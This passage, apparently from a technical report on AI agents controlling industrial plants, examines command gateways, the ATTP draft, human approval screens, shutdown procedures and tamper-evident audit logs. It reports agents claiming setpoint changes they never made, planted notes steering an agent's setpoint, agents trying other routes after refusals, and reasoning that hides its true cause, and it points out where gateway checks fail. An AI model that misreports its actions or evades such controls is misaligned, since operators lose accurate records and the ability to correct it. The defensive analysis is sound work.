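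The layer also gave the researchers a reliable account of what happened, unlike the agents' own reports. In at least four runs, an agent reported setpoint changes it had never made. One agent sent no commands for more than three hours but reported five changes in that time, four of them with values it claimed to have read back from the plant. An operator who relied on its messages would have believed that the plant was under active control.

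*APEXA* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares checks in code with the same rules written into a prompt. Its agents operate instruments at a US X-ray research facility and can move motors. The researchers tested each of four models on a simulated motor controller, in 50 scenarios where a user or a planted text called for a dangerous movement. The models issued 15 unsafe commands in 200 trials when the rules were only in the prompt, and none got through when the rules were in code.

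Zero is the expected result, because the code tests for the same kinds of movement that the scenarios ask for. Of the 15 failures, nine were single movements over a large part of the motor's range and four had targets out of range. A simple comparison of numbers can catch both kinds. But none of the five checks adds up successive moves, so code that blocks one move across 80% of the range would allow two moves of 40%.

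*Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a gateway built for cloud computing. The model submits a structured request with a justification, and the gateway compares both with the true state of the system. In the paper's benchmark, fixed policies blocked 93% of the unsafe requests, and a check that each request matched its justification rejected the remaining 7%. The median delay was 12.4 milliseconds. State data from cloud servers is cleaner than data from a reactor, where a sensor may drift.

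A gateway can also test a command in simulation first. *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (2025) describes such a check for a line that winds material from roller to roller. A language model proposes new controller constants, and the software accepts them only if, in simulation, the motor commands stay within limits on size and rate, performance improves, and the line stays close to its targets even when the simulated machine differs somewhat from the expected one. The last condition addresses the weakness in Rafy's power-grid test, where the simulation missed unsafe commands when its power-line limits were wrong. It helps only if the engineers allow for a large enough difference. The roll-to-roll tests were also simulations, so they don't show how large that difference is on a real machine.

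### The ATTP draft

*ATTP for Industrial Control Systems* (2026), by Sharif of the company CyberSecAI, proposes a gateway specifically for AI agents in plants. ATTP stands for Agent Trust Transport Protocol. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a document that anyone can submit to the IETF, and is not a standard. It is dated 26 August 2026 and expires in February 2027.

Each agent has a passport, a file signed by the plant's certificate authority. It identifies the agent and lists its owner, public key, trust level and capabilities, such as "write_setpoints". It can also limit which network zones and protocols the agent may use and how many write commands it may send per minute. The agent signs every command. A gateway between the business network and the control network checks the signature and the passport, then passes the command to the PLC in an ordinary protocol such as Modbus, so the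 PLC needs no changes.

| Trust level | How the agent proves its identity | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Not at all | None; the gateway blocks it |
| L1 | Signs its own passport | Reading sensors |
| L2 | Verified device | Sending measurements |
| L3 | Certified by the organisation | Writing values |
| L4 | Key bound to hardware | Safety-critical commands |

In Sharif's main example, an agent detects that the pressure in a boiler is too high and tries to reduce the burner setpoint from 850 to 780 °C. It signs a Modbus write with the value 780 and attaches its reason, the measured pressure and a confidence of 0.94. The gateway then goes through twelve steps, which include checking that the passport is genuine, current and not revoked, that the trust level is high enough, that the message is new and less than 30 seconds old, that the signature matches and that the agent may write setpoints.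 In the last step, it checks that 780 is in the safe range. Sharif gives an illustrative total time of 1.87 milliseconds.

If an agent becomes dangerous, the certificate authority sends all gateways a signed revocation, which must take effect within one second. In Sharif's timeline, the boiler's gateway blocks the agent after about 0.2 seconds. An OPC UA revocation list could take much longer to reach every server if an administrator distributes it by hand.

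The draft would give old Modbus equipment proof of which agent sent a command, which it currently lacks. The draft also clearly prohibits falling back to unsigned messages, but it does much less to protect against wrong commands.

### A valid signature on a wrong command

The first eleven of the twelve steps check the message and the sender, and only the last checks the value. Sharif never defines the safe range or explains who sets it, and the passport has no field for it. If the agent had misread the pressure and asked for 920 °C, the request would still have passed the first eleven steps.

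The write limit has a similar weakness, because it restricts the number of commands but not their size. Under Sharif's example limit of ten writes per minute, an agent could make ten small corrections or ten jumps of 70 °C. The log entry in the boiler example includes the previous value of 850, which could be used to limit the size of each change. None of the checks compares the pressure the agent reports with the actual pressure, and the confidence of 0.94 also comes from the agent.

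The example's Modbus address may also be wrong, and the signature would be valid even if it were. The gateway sends the command to address 40001. Many Modbus manuals use 40001 as the name of the first register that a client can write, but the client has to send address 0 to reach it. Address 40001 itself refers to a register about 40,000 places further on. Most PLCs would probably return an error, but one with a register there would accept 780 as some other quantity. Some devices may really use address 40001, so only the boiler's documentation can show whether it is correct.

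The gateway needs a list of the actual registers, with the permitted range for each. A simple address check would not help. *RAG-Based Auto-Configuration for Industrial Fieldbus Devices* (2026) describes software that checks Modbus commands before sending them but accepts any address from 1 to 65534, so it would also let 40001 through.

Sharif argues that ATTP would have prevented the 2021 attack on the water treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, because the gateway would have rejected the attacker's unsigned commands. But Sharif also says the attacker worked through the plant's operator screen. In a plant with ATTP, that screen would presumably have had a passport and signed the attacker's commands, so the gateway would have accepted them. The SCADA gateway in Booz Allen's laboratory had the same weakness.

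### When the gateway fails

Sharif requires a gateway to fail closed, meaning that if it breaks down, it blocks all traffic instead of letting everything through. A spare gateway must take over within 100 milliseconds, and the availability target is 99.999%, or about five minutes of downtime per year.

Failing closed is the right choice for the setpoint agent, because the agent can wait, but it can be dangerous for the people who run the plant. Sharif also wants gateways to check the commands that a water utility's control centre sends to its pumping stations. If one fails closed while a tank is overflowing, the operator can't switch off the pump from the control centre. Blocking all traffic also cuts off the readings, so the operator might not see the tank level.

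Sharif provides a hardware bypass for safety-critical systems, but somebody has to activate it on site with a physical key, which could take an hour at an unstaffed pumping station. A plant can avoid most of this problem by sending only the agents' commands through the gateway and letting operators keep their existing connection.

### What an approver must see

A gateway can enforce only limits that an engineer wrote down in advance. For other commands, such as a setpoint beyond the cumulative limit, plant managers may want a person to decide. CISA recommends limiting AI's active control of plants without a human in the loop.

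*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people make such decisions. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies detailed invoice data into a file and asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows how the agent created the file.

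Eighty volunteers each decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe. They used one of four approval screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Also the exact command | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

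More information helped a lot. The advantage of the last screen over the full log is less certain, because with only 20 people per screen the difference could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, people approved about one unsafe request in four. The tasks involved email, documents and purchasing, and the volunteers came from social media. Trained operators may do better with a process they know, or worse when they are busy with alarms.

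For the reactor, a screen along these lines might look like this:

```
Order        Mara, 13:40: "Hold 80 °C until the sample is back"
Command      Reactor1 TemperatureSetpoint, 80.0 → 81.0 °C
Now          80.2 °C, cooling valve 92% open
Basis        Contractor's note: sensor reads 1 °C high  [open note]
Effect       Setpoint 1 °C above the order
To undo      Write 80.0 °C; cooling takes about 10 minutes
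Valid until  13:55, or until the valve passes 95%
```

The first line lets the approver compare the command with what Mara asked for. The line marked "Basis" shows that the change depends on a contractor's note. An approver who saw only "Set temperature to 81 °C" would not know this. The line on undoing the change is included because *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that permission prompts should show whether an action is recoverable. For the cleaning method, that line would show that the batch is lost.

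The gateway has to fill in this screen from its own records and the PLC's data, because an agent that reports changes it never made could also describe a command wrongly. Hossain and colleagues also warn that reviewers may trust a confident but incorrect summary, so every line should link to its evidence.

### When the plant changes before the command runs

Suppose the request appears at 13:50 and the operator is busy with another unit until 13:54. By then the cooling pump has weakened and the valve is fully open. If the operator approves the request based on outdated readings, the reactor gets a higher setpoint just as it loses its cooling.

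The gateway should therefore check the command again immediately before sending it. An approval counts only if all of these hold:

- The node and the value are exactly those on the approver's screen.
- The current setpoint is still the one on the screen.
- The deadline has not passed.
- The temperature and the valve position are still within the stated limits.

Otherwise the gateway discards the approval and requests a new one with current readings. The first condition matters even in a stable plant. Hossain and colleagues cite research on coding agents in which the action that ran differed from the one the user had approved.

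The approval deadline depends on how quickly the process can change. Five minutes may suit the reactor, but a power grid can change in seconds, so the deadline could pass before anybody has read the request. Commands that must take effect that quickly need fixed limits instead of human approval.

### Approval fatigue

People who see many harmless requests begin to approve requests without reading them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that sends a reviewer five approval requests a day with one that sends five hundred. By the three-hundredth request, the reviewer is likely to click "approve" out of habit and can approve a dangerous command.

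Relying on users to review an agent's actions has already caused problems in coding tools. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had switched to automatic approval. In 31, the approval request showed the command but not its effect.

People may not notice when their attention slips, according to *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), which began with a study of 12 people's everyday use of AI. Letting users write their own rules in advance doesn't solve the problem either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants wrote 140 such rules, but 114 of them only told the agent to ask again when the action came up. Users had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that agents then carried out.

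In Hossain and colleagues' test, the median decision took 33 seconds with the best screen. At that speed, reviewing four setpoint changes an hour would take an operator about two minutes. If a site had 12 agents each making four changes an hour, the 48 decisions would take more than 26 minutes of every hour, which is more than any operator can spare.

A plant can reduce the number by reserving approval for commands that need judgement. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in OpenAI's web agent, which asks for confirmation of some actions, requires active supervision on sensitive sites and refuses the riskiest tasks altogether. For the reactor, it could look like this:

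| Command | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Setpoint within all the gateway's limits | No approval |
| Setpoint more than 5 °C from the operator's last value, but within 70 to 82 °C | Approval by the operator |
| Start of cleaning | Approval by the operator, and an interlock in the PLC |
| Setpoint outside 70 to 82 °C | Refusal; the operator can enter it at the screen |
| Anything in the safety system | Refusal, with no way to approve it |

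*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests testing reviewers by planting known errors. At the reactor, the gateway could occasionally show the operator a request for 85 °C and record the answer. This is safe because the gateway blocks 85 °C even if the operator approves it. If operators approve several such requests, their approvals offer little protection, and the plant can tighten the limits.

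Hossain and colleagues also tried blocking suspicious requests without asking anyone. Their monitor reduced the number of malicious runs that ended in an unsafe action from 52 to 6 out of 120 with one model, and from 58 to 7 with another. With each model, four fewer of the 120 harmless runs were completed. A plant should therefore let software decide what it can, and ask people about cases where the software lacks evidence.

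### Stopping an agent

If an agent misbehaves, the plant has several ways to stop it, and each leaves something running:

| Step | What it stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| The gateway refuses the agent's writes | New commands through the gateway | Anything the PLC has already accepted |
| The server ends the session | All requests in that session | A method that is already running; a new login |
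| An administrator revokes the certificate and the account | New logins, on every server that has the update | A running method; a second bridge with its own account |
| An operator enters a new setpoint | The control loop's use of the agent's value | The heat and material already in the vessel |

Refusing writes at the gateway is the fastest step and the easiest to reverse, so it should come first. An operator should be able to do this by pressing one button, without calling the IT department.

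In OPC UA, a client ends its session by sending a CloseSession request, but a plant can't rely on a malfunctioning agent to send one. A server also ends a session when the client sends nothing for a set time, according to the OPC Foundation's *5.7 Session Service Set*, but an agent stuck in a loop keeps sending requests, which keeps its session open.

An administrator can disconnect an agent by removing its certificate from the server's trust list. The server must then close sessions that use the certificate, but the underlying secure channel can stay open slightly longer. According to the OPC Foundation's *7.10.9 ApplyChanges*, a change to the trust list doesn't affect open channels immediately, so that the administrator's own program can still receive the reply. The server must then make the affected channels renegotiate. Stadelmann reported in *Missing closing of a secure channel after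 trust list update* that the specification did not mention open channels. The OPC Foundation has since corrected this, but a PLC with older software may behave differently, so engineers should test this procedure before relying on it.

Fast revocation doesn't shorten the time until someone notices a problem. Under ATTP, all gateways block a revoked agent within a second, so an agent that sends a command every 2.3 seconds would get at most one more through. If nobody noticed the problem for ten minutes, the agent would already have sent about 260. Refusals can provide an early warning. *Let the Agent Do It?* describes how coding agents try other routes after a refusal, and in one of Joo and Kim's runs the agent tried a different setpoint ten seconds after the first refusal. Joo and Kim ended a run after five refusals in a row, and a plant could set its gateway to do the same.

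### Half-finished sequences

Stopping an agent in the middle of a job can be more dangerous than letting it finish. Suppose it has increased the feed to a reactor and is about to increase the cooling. If the plant revokes its access between the two steps, the reactor gets more reactants but no extra cooling.

When a session ends, the server discards the result of any method still in progress, but the OPC Foundation specifies that this does not determine what the server does with the task. A vessel-cleaning task may therefore continue after the agent's session ends. Another agent that takes over and finds no result might call the method again. The OPC Foundation's *5.12 Method Service Set* warns that conditions in the plant may not allow a method to start again immediately after it has finished.

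An agent's commands can run in the wrong order even if nothing interrupts them. OPC UA lets a client put several method calls into one request, but the server may process them in any order. If bridge software sends "start cooling" and "start feed" in one request, the feed could start first.

The safest remedy is a single method for the whole job, as it is for unsafe combinations of permissions. The PLC can then finish the sequence or pause at a safe point even if the agent stops responding. For jobs that only the agent coordinates, the gateway should keep a running list of steps so that the operator can see where the job stopped.

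CISA advises plants to be able to return any AI-controlled process to conventional automation or manual control, and to set thresholds for when to do so. For the reactor, this means returning to the setpoint in the batch recipe. Joo and Kim similarly restored the original setpoint after every run and read it back.

An automatic return is not always safe, however. After the drift to 70 °C, the vessel may contain a lot of unreacted material. If the gateway immediately restored 80 °C, the material could release heat faster than the cooling can remove it. The gateway should hold the current setpoint, stop the feed if the process allows it, and leave the next step to the operator. The operator needs recent practice running the reactor by hand. CISA warns that people can lose such skills when they depend on AI, so a working fallback includes regular shifts without the agent.

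### Interlocks and safety systems out of reach

The gateway's limits may be wrong, and a tired operator may approve a bad command. Other protections must still work in those cases, so the agent must not be able to change them.

An interlock is a rule in the PLC's program that blocks an action under certain conditions. The reactor's interlock blocks cleaning while the feed valve is open, whether the command comes from the agent, the gateway or the operator. A local/remote switch set to local blocks all network commands, as the motor's setting did in Booz Allen's laboratory. The last protection is the safety instrumented system.

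The benefit of using several protections depends on how independent they are. Suppose the gateway lets through one dangerous command in 100, and the safety system fails to act one time in 100. If these failures are independent, one dangerous command in 10,000 gets past both. But if the agent can change the safety system's limit, one false maintenance note could lead it to raise both the setpoint and the limit, and the safety system would then add almost no protection.

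The agent therefore needs to be unable to write any of the following:

- the limits and bypasses of the safety system
- the interlock logic and the program of the PLC
- the alarm limits
- the rules, counters and user accounts of the gateway
- any software setting that acts as a local/remote switch

The agent may read the safety system's state, preferably from a copy in the PLC so that it needs no connection to the safety system itself.

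Sharif's draft instead lets an agent with trust level L4 and the right clearance send safety-critical commands, including an emergency shutdown, if two gateways verify them. But L4 shows that the agent's key is in secure hardware, not that its model makes good decisions. Two gateways that check the same signature will both accept a mistaken command if it is correctly signed. CISA says language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in plants, and the false reports in Joo and Kim's runs support that position.

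An agent that detects danger can alert the operator, who has a shutdown button, and if nobody reacts, the safety system still shuts off the feed at 95 °C. Letting the agent trigger a shutdown itself could help, because it might recognise a developing fault before any single reading crosses a limit, and a shutdown moves the process towards its safe state. But an attacker could then stop the plant at any time by planting text for the agent to read, and stopping a process suddenly has its own risks. Repeated false shutdowns would also tempt staff to bypass the safety system.

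## Audit records of what an agent did and why

After stopping an agent, plant staff have to find out which values it changed and why. An OPC UA server with auditing can show when a reactor's setpoint went from 80 to 81 °C and which account changed it. The reason is in other records, such as the operator's order and the text the model received, so an investigator needs a way to link these to the server's audit records.

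### What an OPC UA server records

An audit event is a message that a server issues about a client's action. The table follows the OPC Foundation's *6.5 Auditing* and applies only to servers that support auditing.

| Client action | Does the server issue an audit event? |
|---|---|
| Opening or closing a secure channel | Yes, also for failed attempts |
| Logging in, changing the user, ending the session | Yes, also for failed attempts |
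| Writing a value that changes the system, such as a setpoint | Yes, also for failed attempts |
| Calling a method that changes something, such as acknowledging an alarm | Yes, also for failed attempts |
| Changing stored history, adding or deleting nodes | Yes, also for failed attempts |
| Reading a value | Optional, and only for failed attempts |
| Browsing, subscribing to values | Generally no |

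Successful reads leave no event, so the server has no record of which temperature the agent received before it changed the setpoint, or of whether an observer agent copied the whole recipe. The bridge therefore has to log reads itself.

When a session ends, the audit event shows whether the client closed the session, it timed out or something else ended it. This helps an investigator work out whether an agent finished its job or lost its connection partway through.

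The OPC Foundation's *6.4.3 AuditEventType* lists the fields that audit events share. The last row, from the Foundation's *6.4.25 AuditWriteUpdateEventType*, applies only to writes.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| ActionTimeStamp | When the user started the action |
| Status | Whether the server could carry it out |
| ServerId | Which server issued the event |
| ClientAuditEntryId | The identifier of the client's own log entry |
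| ClientUserId | The username, the name in the user certificate, or the owner of the token |
| ClientApplicationUri | The client program (optional) |
| OldValue, NewValue | The value before and after the write; the server may leave the old one empty |

For an anonymous login, the user field is empty. Two of the four bridges compared earlier log in this way by default.

### Linking the logs

The OPC Foundation's *7.32 RequestHeader* describes a text field in every OPC UA request for an audit entry identifier. The client writes an entry in its own log, then sends the entry's identifier with the request. The server copies the identifier into its audit event, so an investigator who finds an odd setpoint in the PLC's log can look up the matching entry in the client's log. The client chooses the identifier, and the server can't verify it.

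A command gateway acts as a server to the bridge and as a client to the PLC, which makes it an aggregating server in OPC UA terms. According to the OPC Foundation's *4.14 Auditing*, such a server writes its own log entry and passes that entry's identifier to the next server. An investigator then has to trace an action back one log at a time, and can't trace it past the gateway if the gateway's log is lost. According to commsvr-com's *Standard Event Types*, the gateway instead passes on the identifier it received, unchanged. An engineer should therefore test which identifier a product actually sends. The identifier field is free text, so a gateway built for agents could send both.

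An aggregating server should also subscribe to the audit events of the servers below it and offer them as one stream. This is useful when one request to the aggregating server starts several machines. If the aggregating server doesn't support auditing, it should at least pass on the client's identifier. Even so, the OPC Foundation considers a whole system not to support auditing if it contains one such server.

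The OPC Foundation's *5.6 LogContext Structures*, from a newer part of the standard, describes a trace identifier that stays the same throughout. The client sends it in an additional header, and the server attaches it to its log records. It has the same length as the trace identifiers in OpenTelemetry, an open-source framework for collecting logs, and the OPC Foundation's *Annex C OpenTelemetry Mapping (Normative)* explains how to convert between the two. An agent's runner that already uses OpenTelemetry could share its identifiers with the plant. Servers that don't support the header ignore it.

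### Where OPC UA auditing falls short

Auditing is optional in the standard. Beckhoff's *Supported features* describes a server that is certified for the "Standard UA Server" profile but does not support auditing. A plant using such a server has to rely on the gateway's log for a record of writes.

A server that issues audit events may not keep them. The OPC Foundation requires audit entries to be available but doesn't require them to be on disk, and it leaves protection against tampering to the manufacturer or the plant. A separate program should therefore subscribe to the events and store them. The open-source library documented in docs.rs' *opcua-server 0.9.1* sends audit events to the same log as its other messages, and a comment in the code suggests that developers move them to a separate file.

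There are no standard fields for the model version, the prompt, the source data, an approval or a reason. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes three possible results of checking a log against a rule: the agent complied, it violated the rule, or the log has too little information to tell. Even one missing field can lead to the third result. For example, if no log has a field for approvals, nobody can determine from the logs whether the operator approved a large setpoint change, however many events they contain.

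### One setpoint change in four logs

At 10:00 Mara, the operator, tells the agent to lower the reactor temperature by 1 degree, but the setpoint rises to 81 °C. The runner labels the order R1-0412, and each program passes the identifier on.

```
RUNNER    10:00:00.10  Order from Mara: "Lower the reactor
                       temperature by 1 degree"
                       Model version; standing instructions, version 14
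                       Input: temperature 80.2 °C (good, 10:00:00.05),
                       setpoint 80.0 °C, no notes or messages
          10:00:02.40  Tool call: TemperatureSetpoint = 81.0

BRIDGE    10:00:02.42  Caller: reactor-agent, with Mara's token
                       Received 81.0, sent 81.0

GATEWAY   10:00:02.43  Entry G88, rules version 7
                       Reaction phase, cooling pump running
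                       Step 1.0 °C, ten-minute total 1.0 °C
                       Allowed, no approval required

PLC       10:00:02.45  Client entry R1-0412/G88
                       User: gateway's account
                       TemperatureSetpoint 80.0 → 81.0, status true
```

The PLC's entry on its own shows an ordinary write by the gateway. The bridge's log adds the person's identity, which bridges often lose, and the gateway's log records why the command passed the checks. Only the runner's log shows that Mara asked for the opposite of that command.

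### Four causes of the same wrong setpoint

The PLC could record the same write after a model error, an injection, a theft or a bad order. The other logs would differ:

| Cause | What the four logs would show |
|---|---|
| Model error | Mara ordered a decrease, the input was correct, and the tool call contains 81 |
| Injected text | Mara ordered "Hold 80 °C", the input includes a note that the sensor reads 1 °C high, and the tool call contains 81 |
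| Stolen credential | The PLC has the write, but the other three logs have no matching entry |
| Operator's wrong instruction | Mara ordered an increase of 1 °C, and all later entries agree |

If someone steals Mara's token and sends orders through the agent, the orders leave entries in all four logs. The record then looks like a wrong instruction from Mara, so the investigator has to check which device the login came from and ask Mara about it.

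The bridge can also cause the error. If the model asked for 79 and the bridge sent 81, a record with only the tool call and the result would make the model look responsible. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) describes this problem in analyses that omit what each program along the way received. AI judges that read failure logs scored at most 0.04 on an agreement scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, while the paper's own method scored 0.77. The bridge's entry above therefore lists both the value it received and the value it sent.

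In long jobs, the runner may replace the earlier conversation with a summary, which can leave out an order. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a test in which such summaries kept only 17% of users' constraints on average. If Mara had said "never above 80 °C" an hour earlier, the model might not have received that sentence at 10:00. The runner therefore has to log the exact input at each step, because an auditor who saw only the full conversation could wrongly conclude that the model ignored the order.

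Shah and Kathrotia tested how much such details help by planting faults in 120 simulated agent runs and having software trace each fault to the step that caused it. The faults included injected text, lost constraints and reused approvals.

| What the log contained | Faults traced to the right step |
|---|---|
| Standard OpenTelemetry records | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% |
| Full records, but without links between pieces of text | 48.3% |
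| Full records | 98.3% |

The tests used faults that the records were designed to reveal, so 98.3% is too optimistic for a plant. The drop to 48.3% is more informative. A plant that lets its agent read notes should log which note each piece of input came from.

### Hash chains

Someone who caused the wrong setpoint may want to change the record afterwards. A hash chain makes this detectable. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from data, and any change to the data almost certainly changes the fingerprint. Each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it:

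hash of entry n = H(entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

If someone changes 81 to 79 in entry 412, that entry's hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 413. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate every later hash, so the plant should regularly copy the latest hash to a system that this person can't change. With hourly copies, they could change at most the last hour of entries without being detected.

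In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested a hash chain on a log of 10,000 agent actions by editing or deleting entries at ten positions. The chain revealed nine of the ten changes but missed the one to the last entry, because no later entry contained its hash. When the program also sealed each batch of 100 entries with a common hash, it detected all ten. The complete system took about 0.05 milliseconds for a typical entry.

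They also publish the batch hashes on a public blockchain, at an estimated cost of $2.30 per 100,000 entries. This helps if the plant and the agent's supplier are in dispute and neither trusts the other's servers. For internal investigations, Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient.

### A second record from outside the agent

A hash chain can't show whether an entry was true when it was recorded. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made an agent's runner omit a model reply in 14 runs and add an invented sentence in another 14. The runner's hash chain passed verification in all 28.

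Records can also be incomplete without any tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used runner for coding agents, rejected some of the model's replies, such as those containing several tool calls, and saved neither the replies nor the rejections. This affected 19 of 28 runs in one set. At the reactor, such a log would omit an attempt by the model to change three setpoints at once.

Even careful readers often miss alterations to an agent's records. When Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records, human reviewers recognised 37% of the altered records and wrongly suspected 10% of the unaltered ones. Mechanically comparing each record with a second one worked much better. Software outside the runner made the second record by logging all traffic with the model and the processes and file changes on the computer. In the test with rules fixed in advance, the comparison exposed 64 of 66 alterations.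 The check for added or changed text raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records, and the check for missing text flagged only SWE-agent's real omissions.

A plant already has part of such a second record, because the gateway and the PLC log every command that reaches them. If the runner's log contains a setpoint change that the PLC never received, the agent or the runner has reported something that did not happen, as agents did in Joo and Kim's tests. To check the runner's record of its exchanges with the model, the plant can put a small logging program between the two.

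Logging that traffic isn't enough if the bridge gives the model a false reading, because the same false number appears in both records. Dai and colleagues tested a similar case, in which a program changed failed software test results to passes before they reached the model or the record. The computer's process log exposed the change in all 11 runs where it occurred. The plant's equivalent is the historian, if it gets temperatures directly from the PLC rather than through the bridge.

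### Clocks, storage and trade secrets

If the PLC's clock is three seconds slow, its log dates the write to 09:59:59, before Mara gave the order. The shared identifier still shows which entries belong together, but the investigator also has to compare them with temperature readings and changes that people made at the screen. All the computers should take their time from one source. An OPC UA request also contains the time the client sent it. If the server logs this next to its own time, the investigator can see any large difference between the two clocks.

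An agent that makes a call every 2.3 seconds makes about 37,600 calls a day. At 512 bytes per entry, the size used in Bindschaedler and colleagues' system, one log grows by about 19 megabytes a day, or 7 gigabytes a year. The model's inputs take far more space, but most of each input repeats the previous one, so the runner can store each piece of text once and refer to it by its hash.

A server's own log is a poor place to keep these records. The OPC Foundation lets a server delete the oldest log record when its buffer is full, and its *5 LogObjectType* makes keeping records through a restart optional. A buffer for 10,000 records would last less than six and a half hours at one record per call. Apart from any legal minimum, the plant should keep the four logs for as long as a customer might complain about a batch. If an agent saves notes for later jobs, Shah and Kathrotia advise keeping the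 source of each note for as long as the note.

The logs can also contain trade secrets, because the model's input may include the recipe and its output the setpoints. The OPC Foundation restricts audit events to authorised users and allows a server to hide sensitive fields from the others. Replacing a setpoint with its hash doesn't hide it. There are only 281 values between 60 and 88 °C in steps of 0.1 °C, so anyone could hash them all and compare the results. A keyed hash prevents this because calculating it also requires a secret key.

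Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each entry with its own key. The plant can then give an outside investigator the keys to three entries out of a thousand and keep the rest secret. But if a court orders the plant to hand over the key for a whole batch, the investigator can decrypt everything in it.

A plant that uses a cloud model has less control over these secrets. Dai and colleagues retrieved a provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls in one set of runs, and the copies were identical to their own log. Such copies are good evidence because the plant can't alter them, but the provider also has the recipe.

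### The model's explanation as evidence

An investigator could ask the model why it wrote 81. Many models also produce written reasoning before they act, and the runner may have stored it. The real cause may have been the contractor's note, even if the stored reasoning gives a different, plausible explanation, such as "The cooling valve is almost fully open, so a slightly higher setpoint will protect the equipment."

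*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments on whether a model's explanation mentions what influenced its answer. In one, researchers added a hint such as "the answer is C" to a question. Models often chose the hinted answer, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another case, a model invented arithmetic that led to the number in the hint. Similarly, a planted maintenance note could influence an agent's choice of setpoint without appearing in its explanation.

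These are older models, and Barez and colleagues mention a warning that tests with hints can exaggerate the problem. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), models trained to reason are more faithful than others but still far from perfect. Reasoning can also poorly predict the action that follows. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), agents carried out the decisions they had stated but often drew the wrong conclusions from their own reasoning.

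Written reasoning still has some value. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) cites studies in which explanations helped predict a model's behaviour, though it is still hard to predict when an explanation will be misleading. If the reasoning mentions the contractor's note, the investigator knows where to look first, but the note may have caused the change even if the reasoning doesn't mention it.

Several facts can be established without any explanation:

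- whether the command matches the order
- whether the readings in the model's input match the historian
- whether each program sent on the value it received
- which rules and approvals let the command through
- what the temperature did afterwards

To find out whether the note caused the change, the plant can rerun the model on the recorded input, both with and without the note. Each version needs many runs because the model's output varies. If the model chose 81 in 18 of 20 runs with the note and in 1 of 20 without it, the note almost certainly influenced the decision. The test requires the same model version, which a cloud provider may have withdrawn. The tools must return recorded values so that no command reaches the real reactor.

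Researchers disagree about whether to store a model's reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out of their records because its form differs between models, it can reveal private information, and a provider's contract may forbid logging it. Barez and colleagues recommend continuing to use it for monitoring while testing its reliability. A plant that is allowed to store it probably should, in a field labelled as the model's own text. The field for the reason for a setpoint change should contain the operator's order or the recipe step, which the runner can copy from its source without querying the model.

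## Official guidance and law on agents in control networks

Government agencies recommend many of the measures described so far, including separate identities, human approval and a way back to manual control, but the law requires few of them specifically for AI agents. The most relevant official document is the December 2025 guidance that CISA wrote with eight partner agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance is voluntary and explicitly covers AI agents.

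### What the nine agencies ask for

The agencies want a plant to consider first whether an established tool would do the job. NSA (2025), one of the nine, summarises this as using AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks. In an invented example, a company considers AI that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. It sets targets in advance: 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs, and data collection using at most 80% of the network's bandwidth. A plant could set similar targets for the reactor's agent and compare it with an ordinary program, such as the table of rules in Alhazmi's experiment.

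If the plant goes ahead, four recommendations affect how it connects the agent:

- **Data flow.** The plant should push data out to the AI system, so that the system needs no standing access into the control network.
- **Control.** The plant should limit active control by AI without a person in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.
- **Identity.** Logs should show the AI under an identity distinct from those of ordinary users and machines.
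- **Fallback.** Any process that uses AI should be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation.

Many bridges don't fully meet the third recommendation. The plant's logs can't meet it if an agent works through an engineer's session or a shared account.

CISA and its partners also advise plants to have suppliers state in the contract which AI features a product contains and where its models run. Plants should keep the ability to switch those features off. Without these measures, a software update could add an agent to a SCADA system that the plant had assessed without one. They recommend running new AI systems first on test equipment, then on realistic hardware outside production, and finally in the plant.

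The guidance is much less detailed about agents that write to the control system. Its example of how to monitor an AI system is a maintenance tool with read-only access. The agencies leave each plant to decide how large a setpoint change must be to need approval, and how often an agent may write.

### Advice for agents, written for IT

Six agencies, including Australia's national cybersecurity centre (ASD's ACSC), published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May 2026. The document has far more detail about agents, but it is written for IT environments and refers readers to the December guidance for governance in plants.

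The guidance recommends giving each agent its own cryptographic keys and listing it in a registry. Systems should refuse any agent or key that isn't on the list. An agent should prove its identity again before every privileged call, and a central service should check each request. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Agents should have no write access to logs.

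Most of this suits the reactor, but OPC UA authenticates a user only once per session, so a command gateway would have to check each request. The agencies also recommend mutual TLS, in which both sides present certificates, to ensure that a sender can't later deny a message. TLS doesn't ensure this, because both sides share the session keys, as they do in OPC UA, and either could have produced the message.

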